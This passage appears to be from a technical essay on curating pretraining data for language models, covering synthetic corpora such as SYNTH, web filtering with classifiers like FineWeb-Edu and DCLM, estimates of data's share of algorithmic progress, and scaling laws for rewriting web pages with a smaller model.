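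### A corpus with no web text

The phi team gave up on all-synthetic training because it weakened the models' factual knowledge. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Pleias and several European universities, tries the approach again with a different recipe. The paper attributes the weakness of the earlier corpora to their reliance on a single template, the textbook, which made the text too uniform.

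The new corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens and was built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. One model writes questions about each passage, with random settings for question type, difficulty, style, language and the person asking. A second model receives the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes out reasoning and an answer. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply, so that a model trained on the corpus doesn't learn to answer everything with confidence. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and the use of sources. Because the corpus includes instructions and reasoning, training has a single stage, whereas developers normally train a model on general text first and then teach it to follow instructions.

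The researchers used equal compute to train three copies of a model with about 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational documents from the web. The Wikipedia and web models could not give valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers trained them further on conversations and exam questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on 22 multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on eight tests with open answers. Removing the written reasoning from SYNTH left the multiple-choice average almost unchanged, so the gain on those tests came from something else.

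Format may still explain part of the lead. The two web models stayed at chance on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects, even after extra training, but that training used only about 0.2% of their compute. Qwen3-0.6B, an open model of the same size, is a more demanding comparison. It scored 4.7 points higher than the SYNTH model on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points higher on the open ones, but it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, almost 230 times the SYNTH model's 158 billion.

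Its knowledge is narrow, as one would expect. When the researchers asked their largest model to describe subjects from the source articles, 82% of its checkable statements were correct. For subjects outside those articles, it declined to answer 67% of the time, and only 62% of its checkable statements were correct. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7% of the time and got 81% right.

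SYNTH changes the conclusion about all-synthetic corpora for small models. These models clearly learn better from varied questions and answers based on reliable passages than from a generic textbook, and better than from web text when the tests are mostly questions. SYNTH doesn't overturn the phi-4 finding that a model needs broad sources to acquire broad knowledge. The largest SYNTH model uses about a billion parameters for each token, and the researchers say that larger models will need more source articles and harder exercises. They also suggest that some of the behaviour they had to design by hand might be easier to learn from ordinary text.

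### When the teacher's compute counts

Training on a synthetic corpus is a form of distillation, since the student model learns from another model's output. The gain comes from data, because the student's design and learning algorithm may stay the same while only the text or the training signal improves. Ho cites the phi series, which the researcher Beren Millidge offers as evidence that better data explains much of the recent progress in AI software. Ho is not fully convinced, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

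The compute multipliers for phi-1 and SYNTH count only the student's training. A fuller version adds the compute behind the corpus:

multiplier = R / (S + (G + T)/n)

R is the compute needed to reach the same score on raw text, S is the compute used to train the student, G is the compute used to write the corpus, T is the compute used to train the teacher, and n is the number of students that share the corpus and the teacher.

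DistilBERT, the early example that used 3% of its teacher's training compute, shows how much the multiplier depends on n, the number of students. Suppose the teacher, BERT, took 1 unit of compute and the two models are equally good. With one student, the total is 1.03 units, so the multiplier is slightly below 1 and the developer saves no compute. The multiplier rises to 7.7 with ten students and 25 with a hundred.

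GPT-3.5 wrote nearly 1.2 billion tokens of phi-1's training data. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, so at two FLOPs per parameter per token, generating that text took about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, as much as phi-1's entire training. Including this compute halves phi-1's compute advantage over StarCoder, from a factor of 220 to about 110. Including GPT-3.5's own training as well would eliminate the saving, because training a model of that size on even 300 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than three times what StarCoder's training took.

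SYNTH is an example from 2026. The model that writes its questions has 12 billion parameters. If a model of that size wrote all 80 billion tokens, the writing took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, more than three times the compute used to train the student with 600 million parameters. Counting the writing would reduce Qwen3's training compute from almost 230 times the student's to about 50 times, without including the compute used to train the teacher. However, several students have already been trained on the corpus, and because it is public, others can use it without generating the text again.

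Whether to count G and T depends on the question. A comparison of how fast learners advance should leave out both, just as nobody adds an author's years of study to the time a student spends with a textbook. A company that wants a cheap copy of an existing model should count G but not T, because somebody has already paid to train the teacher. A forecast for a fixed stock of chips, such as Davidson and Houlden's, has to include both.

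phi-4 offers some encouragement to a leading developer, who has no stronger teacher to learn from, because it beat its own teacher, GPT-4o, in mathematics and science. Abdin and colleagues did not simply copy GPT-4o's answers. They collected tens of millions of problems that people had written, generated several answers to each question and kept the most common one, and ran programs to see whether they worked. Questions on which all the answers agreed were too easy, and they discarded those along with the ones on which no two answers agreed. A corpus made this way can be more accurate than its teacher usually is, but only in subjects where voting or testing can expose a mistake. It also raises G, because each example that survives takes several attempts, and harder problems take more of them.

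## Filtering the web, 2019 to 2025

Filtering mostly avoids the question of how to count a teacher model's compute, because people wrote the pages and the developer only chooses among them. Researchers have also measured filtering over more years than any other kind of curation, so they can say how much compute better filtering has saved.

### From a crawl to a corpus

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that began in 2007. Two teams published every step they took to turn it into training data, and tested most of those steps. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes DCLM-Baseline and a competition in which researchers filter the same pool of 240 trillion tokens and train models with a fixed recipe,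 so that only the data differs.

A web page is code that includes menus, advertisements and cookie notices as well as the main text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but it keeps much of this clutter. Li and colleagues extracted the text again with stricter software. A small model trained on the new text averaged 24.1 across 22 tests, up from 20.7 with Common Crawl's version. On this scale, guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

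Simple rules then remove the worst pages. Penedo and colleagues blocked adult sites by address, kept pages that a language detector classed as English, and dropped pages with too much repetition. This left 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots.

The web is also full of copies, such as mirror sites and reposted articles. To find them, the FineWeb team used MinHash, which reduces a page's five-word sequences to a fingerprint of 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group. For pages that share a fraction s of their five-word sequences, the chance of this is

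1 − (1 − s^8)^14

That is 5% for pages that are half alike, 77% for pages three quarters alike, and more than 99.9% for pages nine tenths alike.

When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them did little better than before. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that survived was worse than the 90% the team had removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the procedure had probably removed them from the early ones. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better.

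The failed attempt still gave the team a good and a bad version of the same snapshot to compare. They computed more than 50 statistics for both and looked for values that differed between them. From these they derived 16 rules and kept the three that helped most in training. One drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and the other two drop pages with many repeated or very short lines. Applying these and a few rules from an older corpus left 15 trillion tokens, which the team released as FineWeb.

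### What the classifier learns to keep

Rules can detect broken pages but not dull or useless ones. The FineWeb team had a large model rate a sample of pages and a small one predict the ratings for the rest, as phi-1's developers had done with code. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team told it to judge their value for primary and middle school, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Rating all 15 trillion tokens with Llama 3 would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than three times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The small model took 6,000 hours on one advanced chip, less than Li and colleagues needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages it scored at 3 or above, which contain 1.3 trillion tokens.

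Li and colleagues used a simpler classifier, based only on words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them random pages from the cleaned crawl and half examples of good text. The good examples were instructions with answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the highest-scoring tenth of the pages that passed the earlier steps. The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool.

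Models trained on the filtered pages scored 41.0 with these examples of good text but only 35.7 when Wikipedia articles replaced them. The simple classifier also beat more elaborate methods, including one that asks a language model whether each page is helpful. Human judgments of quality were of limited use.

Adding sources that people regard as high quality could lower a model's test scores. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of DCLM-Baseline with Wikipedia, books, academic papers, forum answers and code, the average score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same additions improved weaker web corpora.

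### How much compute the filters save

A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 33.6% on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects, after training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. With Matrix, the next best open corpus on this exam, a model of the same size needed 300 billion tokens to reach about the same score, which is a multiplier of 7.9. With FineWeb, which doesn't use the educational classifier, the score was about 33% after 350 billion tokens, which implies a multiplier of about 9 for the classifier alone. But guessing scores 25%, so all these models had learned very little, and the classifier raised the average over all the team's tests by only about 2%.

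Li and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with the private corpora used to train Meta's Llama models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 48.9 on the 22 tests after 280 billion tokens, while Llama 2, at the same size, scored 49.2 after 2 trillion, about 7 times as many. In a longer run, with some code and mathematics added, their model did about as well as Llama 3 8B on 53 tests with 6.6 times less compute. Both ratios may overstate the benefit of filtering. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, so some of Llama's compute may have gone into skills that the tests barely cover.

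*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a controlled comparison, gives smaller numbers. It reports scaling curves for more than 500 models trained on different selections from two web corpora. Compared with using no quality classifier, the best selection method had a multiplier of 4.7 on both corpora. Compared with the DCLM classifier, its multiplier was 1.8 on one corpus and 2.5 on the other. Dividing 4.7 by these two figures suggests that the DCLM classifier saved a factor of 1.9 to 2.6 on pages that had already passed the rules. Gundlach and colleagues read the *DataComp-LM* results similarly. They cite a claimed tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline but find most older web corpora within a factor of 3 of one another.

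### Seven corpora and seven model recipes

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment that separates the effect of better data from that of better models over the period from 2019 to 2025. For each year they chose one public corpus and one published model recipe, meaning the network's design and training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

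Patel and Han tested seven recipes on each of seven corpora, with one training run at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs for each of the 49 combinations. To draw scaling curves, they used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs and at least three runs for each point. At every budget they chose the model size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the model's own corpus. They scored the models on OLMES, the suite of ten fairly easy tests.

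At 10^19 FLOPs, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a multiplier of 12.0, meaning that a model trained on the 2025 corpus needed about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOPs to match the score of one trained on the 2019 corpus. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a multiplier of 3.7.

Multiplying these would suggest a total gain of 44. When Patel and Han changed both together, however, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds over six years to

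1.57^6 ≈ 15

Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 a year gives a total between 11 and 20, so the uncertainty they report doesn't close the gap. A developer who already had the 2025 corpus would gain only another factor of 1.25 (15/12) from the 2025 recipe, while one who already had the recipe would gain a factor of about 4 (15/3.7) from the corpus. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for between about half and nine tenths of the total, depending on which change comes first.

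Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because giving each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. Both results can be true, because gains that add up in points don't necessarily multiply in compute when the scaling curves have different slopes.

The gain of 12 lies within Davidson and Houlden's range of 3 to 300, but the baseline is OpenWebText, not human study material. Reddit users had already picked out the pages in OpenWebText, so the gain over an unfiltered crawl might have been larger.

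The effect of scale on the gain is also uncertain. The largest budget, 10^19 FLOPs, was 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so no OpenWebText text had to be repeated. At 10^21 FLOPs, the model would need 58 billion tokens, which would take more than six passes over OpenWebText. The measured gain from newer corpora could then rise because they are larger, even if the benefit of choosing better pages shrank.

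### Data's share of software progress

The experiment resembles one that Beren Millidge had proposed in August 2025, when he argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He pointed out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He also said that AI companies pay around a billion dollars a year to each of the largest suppliers of human-labelled data. Millidge acknowledged that he was arguing from experience and had no detailed evidence. His comparison of Qwen3 and Llama 2 also mixes data quality with quantity, since Qwen3's training data had about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2's had 2 trillion.

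Ho took up the argument in a review for Epoch AI. His best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, which would be a factor of a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks better data is an important part of the explanation, but he also considers the rival explanation that a few design changes save more compute in larger models.

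Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence for this rival explanation. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By extrapolating such trends, they account for a gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023 without assuming any improvement in data. An earlier study by Ho and others had put the total gain at 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 for data and everything else Gundlach and colleagues left out. Ho objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. He adds that AI improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

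Data may have contributed more than the remaining 6.5. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the estimate of 22,000 was based on loss, and that better training data mainly improves results on tests of knowledge and reasoning and does little to lower loss on a fixed text.

Byrnes made his own rough estimate from nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on the 22 tests from *DataComp-LM*. Training it cost $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a difference of 600 times. He suggests that this might break down as follows:

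6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit, and nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu. Byrnes's figure of 8 is close to the 12 that Patel and Han measured, but it adds little support, because Byrnes chose the four factors to fit the total.

One reader objected to Byrnes's argument because Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations. As a counterexample, the reader offered Gopher, a 2021 model that matches two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and without distillation or text written for training. The reader attributed this to better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books, so its advantage could equally come from data. Another reader objected to separating algorithms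 from data, because better algorithms produce better synthetic data. Filtering raises the same difficulty, since FineWeb-Edu could not have been made without a good classifier.

Patel and Han's experiment is the best evidence in this dispute because it changes one thing at a time. But they cite an estimate of threefold progress a year, which would compound to a factor of 729 over six years, and they reproduced only a factor of 15. They used the same tokenizer throughout, left out synthetic text and paid experts, and worked at too small a scale to capture some improvements in model design. Data accounted for most of the progress they reproduced, but they can't say what produced the rest of the estimated gain.

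### Why large models need filters less

Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from clean data because they have so little capacity to waste. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of junk to their 670-million-token web sample. One was random strings of letters. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled, up to eight times as much text as the original sample.

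A model with 15 million parameters did worse with the junk at every length of training. A model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens, except in the most extreme mixture, where its loss was still falling. A shuffled sentence about Paris still has "France" near "Paris", so a large model can learn something from it. Random strings contain nothing to learn, but the harm they did also shrank as models grew.

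Mohri and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple linear model that must learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some junk. If the model has room for r tasks, its lowest possible error is

noise + σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + …

where σ² is the error from leaving a task out, and the tasks run from most to least important. A small model has to leave some out, and a common but useless task can crowd out a rare useful one. Once r is at least the number of tasks, the sum is zero and junk does no harm. Real language models are much more complicated, but the same thing may happen inside them.

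False statements are more dangerous than junk, because a model can't fit both a true and a false answer to the same question. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web pages on exam topics such as astronomy and genetics. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one, so false statements are probably not a large problem in the crawl as a whole.

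This affects the estimate of 3 to 300 times, because a multiplier measured on a small model probably overstates how much filtering helps a large one. *DataComp-LM* found that the ranking of ten corpora hardly changed between models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. That doesn't rule out a smaller benefit for larger models, because the gaps between corpora could have shrunk without changing the ranking, and Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text to choose from.

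### Strictness, repetition and the compute budget

A strict filter also leaves less text for training. A trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which means more than five passes over DCLM-Baseline or 15 over FineWeb-Edu. Developers often train on many more tokens than this rule suggests, so that a smaller, cheaper model reaches the same ability. Mohri and colleagues take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, even a 10-billion-parameter model would need 6 trillion tokens, more than DCLM-Baseline contains.

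*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* gives a formula for how repetition wears out good data, based on models that match images to captions. The error after n samples follows a·n^b + d, where b is negative and a larger |b| means more useful data. With each repetition, the usefulness declines:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats after which the usefulness has halved. A developer who fits b and τ separately for good, middling and poor data can predict which mixture will work best for a given budget without training on every mixture. Keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data worked best when training ran for 32 million samples, but at 640 million the loosest filter tested, which kept 40%, did best.

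For language models too, the best share of data to keep grows with compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* puts it at 3% for 10^20 FLOPs and 30% for 10^23. The share grew even when no text was repeated in training, so avoiding repetition can't be the only reason to keep more. Larger models also seem to benefit from variety.

Researchers disagree about how far to take filtering. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Alex Fang and others (2025) in which repeating the best text beat using more text of lower quality, at least on small budgets. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) also favors repetition, comparing a single pass over broad German web text with about 3.6 passes over a dense core of 28 billion tokens. Earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and others found that returns diminish after about four passes, so both results could hold for short training runs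 but not for long ones. Repetition within a corpus is a separate problem. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies the compute wasted when a tenth of the training tokens are repeats, in models of up to 344 million parameters. It also warns that filtering out too much repetitive text could remove useful material in less common languages.

In 2026 Mohri and colleagues tested filters on models of up to 7 billion parameters, though with samples of at most 10 billion tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on raw web text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus cleaned by rules, after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens. It took three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten passes with 10 billion. The training needed for raw text to overtake filtered text grows faster than the sample, so their estimate for the full crawl is as high as 10^30 FLOPs. That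 is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Filtering should therefore remain useful for some years, but with looser filters and probably smaller multipliers.

### Text that resembles the test

The gain from a filter varies widely from test to test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* includes results for 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using about 6 × 10^22 FLOPs. The targeted filter in the last column keeps web pages that resemble practice questions for the same ten tests.

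| Test | No classifier | DCLM classifier | Targeted filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 54.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 77.8 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 60.5 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 80.7 | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 43.8 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| Average of ten tests | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |

The DCLM classifier improved the MMLU score by 8.5 points but did not improve scores on tests of everyday scenes, physical common sense or general knowledge. Its examples of good text were instructions and explanations, which resemble an academic exam more than a quiz or a description of daily life. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has a similar bias, favouring pages on education and history over those on business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts Wikipedia better but ordinary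 web pages worse than one trained on FineWeb.

Targeting the tests directly worked best on those tests, with multipliers over unfiltered text from 1.8 to 10.4 depending on the test. On other tasks, the targeted model averaged 44.2, while the model trained with the DCLM classifier averaged 46.3. When the filter targeted 39 other tests and the researchers scored the model on the original ten, it did about as well as the DCLM-classifier model or better. A filter can therefore select generally useful text if its target is broad enough.

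The same bias affects the gain of 12 that Patel and Han measured, because OLMES favours explanatory English prose and later corpora contain more of it. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thiziri Nait Saada and others in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. The gain is real for a developer who wants a model to pass exams or explain science, but Davidson and Houlden ask about learning in general, so part of the gain should count as relevance rather than quality.

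### A finite stock

Filtering also has less and less room to improve training data. The seven corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are mostly different selections from the same crawl, and no selection can be better than the best pages in it. Estimates of all the text on the public internet run from 200 to 500 trillion tokens, and the pool for *DataComp-LM* already contains 240 trillion. A developer who has moved from the average page to the best 2% can't gain as much by filtering again. Stricter selection would leave too little text for a large model, so any further gain has to come from new text or from rewriting the pages that filters now discard.

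## Rewriting web documents with a language model

A language model can rewrite a page that has useful facts but poor writing into good training text, whereas a filter can only keep or discard the page. Rewriting is the form of curation closest to Davidson and Houlden's outstanding communicator, because it improves the presentation while keeping most of the facts the same.

### One passage in three forms

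The developer gives a model, the rewriter, a web page and an instruction such as "turn this into a tutorial". The output goes into the training corpus, usually alongside ordinary pages. Suppose a blog contained this invented passage:

> Finally dealt with the kettle!! Our water is really hard so the bottom was all white crust (limescale, calcium carbonate). Half vinegar half water, boiled it, left it an hour, gone. Rinse twice though or your tea tastes of salad.

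A tutorial version might read:

> How to remove limescale from a kettle. Step 1: Fill the kettle with equal parts vinegar and water. Step 2: Boil the mixture and leave it for an hour. Step 3: Pour it away and rinse the kettle twice to remove the taste.

And as questions and answers:

> What is the white crust inside a kettle? It is limescale, or calcium carbonate, which comes from hard water. How do you remove it? Boil equal parts vinegar and water in the kettle, leave it for an hour and rinse twice.

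Neither version adds a fact, but real rewrites often add facts while also making the text clearer. If the rewriter had explained that the acid in vinegar dissolves calcium carbonate, it would have passed on something from its own training, and the student model would have gained from distillation as well as from clearer presentation.

### Why a restatement might teach more

Rewriting web text may help a model learn because the new text packs more facts into each token, words the same fact in several ways, or resembles the way people later use the model. For *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI tested these explanations in small experiments, training billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. The baseline model was trained on two passes through 10 billion tokens of good web text and averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks.

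Replacing the second reading with plain summaries of the same pages raised the average to 46.7%. Cosmopedia's textbooks, which a much larger model had written, raised it to 47.1%, so summarising provided most of their benefit. But the company's full recipe, which mixes many styles of rewriting, reached 50.4%, so density can't be the whole explanation.

Matching the training text to the format of later use helped only slightly. People mostly use language models by chatting with them, but under 4% of web text is conversational. When DatologyAI raised the share of natural conversation in the corpus from 3.7% to 20%, the score rose from 43.2% to 44.0%. Raising the share to 50% added another 0.1 points.

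Variety of style mattered most in long training runs. A corpus rewritten only as questions and answers gave an early gain that levelled off, while the gain from mixed styles kept growing.

### From WRAP to BeyondWeb

Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, or WRAP, in 2024. Earlier synthetic corpora had relied on a large model's knowledge, but WRAP used fairly small models to restate the knowledge in web pages. It made training more than three times as fast. A rewriter with 1.8 billion parameters gave most of the improvement that one with 7 billion did, which suggests that the model being trained was not simply absorbing a large model's knowledge.

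Maini then worked on BeyondWeb at DatologyAI, which released the results in August 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the score the same model reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold reduction. It needed 66.2 billion tokens to match the score from 180 billion tokens of a corpus containing Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth, a 2.7-fold reduction, so a developer who already trains on Nvidia's rewritten pages has about a third as much to gain.

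Even the 2.7 figure may overstate the method's advantage, because Nemotron-Synth made up only 40% of the rival corpus and the other 60% was ordinary RedPajama. DatologyAI also started from a carefully selected part of DCLM, so some of its advantage over RedPajama comes from filtering. The company sells the platform behind BeyondWeb, so it has a commercial interest in large multipliers.

Unlike the gains from filtering, the gain from BeyondWeb did not shrink in larger models. Its lead over RedPajama was 6.7 points for the model with one billion parameters, 7.3 for three billion and 7.1 for eight billion. However, this range of sizes is narrow, and the smallest model trained on over five times as many tokens as the others.

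### Which prompts, rewriters and pages work best

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting methods under equal conditions. They generated more than a trillion tokens and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Each corpus was half rewritten text and half the best-rated part of FineWeb. They used the results to build FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion rewritten tokens.

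The instruction given to the rewriter made the largest difference. A model trained on DCLM alone averaged 13.8 on 12 tests. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems with solutions raised the average to 15.3, while tables gave 14.8, FAQs 14.5 and tutorials 14.3. Paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia (13.1) and summaries (13.0) did worse than DCLM alone.

The size of the rewriter mattered much less. With the word-problem instruction, a rewriter with a billion parameters gave better results than one with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8). The pattern was much the same for students with up to 6.2 billion parameters, so small students were not the reason. A larger rewriter did better only with an elaborate instruction to plan before writing. DatologyAI had found a similar plateau at around three billion parameters.

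Among rewriters of similar size, SmolLM2 produced the best training text even though it followed instructions least reliably. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 math word problems each from SmolLM2 and Qwen3. Qwen3 followed the required format every time, while SmolLM2 supplied a complete solution in only 68% of cases. But 115 of Qwen3's outputs began with the same words, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. The researchers concluded that variety mattered more than consistency. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

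Rewriting can make some of the pages that filters discard useful for training. A student trained on a corpus that was half rewritten text from the worst-rated pages of FineWeb scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for a student trained only on the best-rated pages. But in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, scores still ranged from 13.0 to 14.8 depending on the source pages, a wider gap than the one between their best instruction and DCLM. Their conclusion that source quality has minimal impact if the rest of the corpus is good therefore seems too strong.

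They also warn that text can raise scores by resembling the tests without being better training text. Training on tables raised the score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM, which adds about 1.6 points to the average across 12 tests. The tables that went into FinePhrase beat DCLM by 3.4 points on average, so much of their lead may come from this one skill. Rewritten text did slightly worse than DCLM on tests of everyday common sense, and mixing in ordinary pages recovered most of the loss.

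### A scaling law for rewriting

These experiments leave open how much of a corpus should be rewritten, and whether the gain survives once the rewriter's compute is included. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, addressed both questions in October 2026 by extending the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D, R, T) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

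N, D and the first two terms are as before. R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct natural tokens available.

E(R) replaces the old constant E. It is the loss that a perfect model would have after unlimited training on the mixture:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

To derive this, Roberts and colleagues divide the test text into two parts. Natural pages cover the first part, which has weight λₙ, better than rewrites do. Rewrites contain such text only ρₙ times as often as natural pages, with ρₙ below 1. If rewrites make up a share R of the mixture, the frequency of this text relative to a purely natural corpus is therefore (1 − R) + ρₙR = 1 − (1 − ρₙ)R. Loss is a negative logarithm of probability, so the first logarithm gives the loss added by removing natural text. The second logarithm covers the part that rewrites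 handle better, which has weight λₛ, and lowers the loss as R grows. At the best share, one more rewrite would add as much loss in the first part as it removes in the second.

F is a penalty for repetition:

F(R, D, T) = P(1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

The quantity (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the natural text. The penalty is zero for a single pass and rises with each additional pass, but adding rewrites reduces it. P and s are constants fitted to the data. When natural text is plentiful, F disappears.

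The formula assumes that rewriting changes the level the loss eventually reaches, but not how fast it falls. To check this, Roberts and colleagues took the best runs at nine compute budgets and subtracted from each run's loss the loss of the matching run without rewrites. The differences lay close to a single curve, although the largest budget was more than 3,000 times the smallest.

### The best share of rewrites

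Roberts and colleagues count the rewriter's work in the budget:

total compute = 6ND + 4NᵣDR

Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. For each token it writes, the rewriter reads about one token of the source. Reading or writing a token takes two FLOPs per parameter.

Researchers trained models on mixtures of FineWeb-Edu and FinePhrase's rewrites of it, with eleven shares of rewrites from 0 to 100%. On general web text, the best share came out below 10% at a budget of 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and at 32% for 10^22. Rewriting takes more compute relative to training when the model being trained is small. At the lower budget, the best model has about 0.3 billion parameters, so producing a rewrite with the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 takes nearly four times as much compute as training on it. For a model with 22 billion parameters, producing a rewrite adds only 5% to the compute of training on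 it.

The team fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, then trained four 22-billion-parameter models with 33 times as much compute. The loss at 32% was within 1.1% of the forecast. The table gives losses in bits per byte (the usual loss converted to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes), and lower is better.

| Share of rewrites | General text | Mathematics | Code | Correct answers on school and academic questions |
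|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

The gains in mathematics and code are very large, but they seem to come more from distillation than from better teaching. SmolLM2's training data included special collections of mathematics and code, which FineWeb-Edu largely lacks. For these subjects, the best share of rewrites eventually reaches 100%, presumably because the rewriter's training data covered them better than the pages do.

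"General text" is an average over 16 sources that range from Wikipedia to Twitter. One of them, computer code, accounts for 32% of the improvement. On Wikipedia and ordinary web pages the loss hardly changed, and the proportion of correct answers rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

### A student that beat its rewriter

The model trained on 32% rewrites had a lower loss on 10 of the 16 sources than SmolLM2, the model that produced the rewrites, despite using about a tenth as much training compute. So a model can surpass the one that prepared its training text, at least in predicting some kinds of writing.

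However, the model trained without any rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six of those sources, and the margins on the other four were small. The comparison also used the version of SmolLM2 trained to follow instructions, and that training had made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The student beat the version from before that training on only three sources. The student was also 13 times as large as its rewriter. Roberts and colleagues' results show that a student can outperform its rewriter, but the rewrites themselves did not make this student much better than its rewriter.

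Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrased text would stop helping models with more than seven billion parameters. The gain at 22 billion parameters is evidence against that projection.

### The compute multiplier after counting the rewriter

Generation adds 4NᵣR/(6N) to the training compute. With a rewriter as large as the student and 32% rewrites, that is

(4 × 0.32)/6 ≈ 0.21

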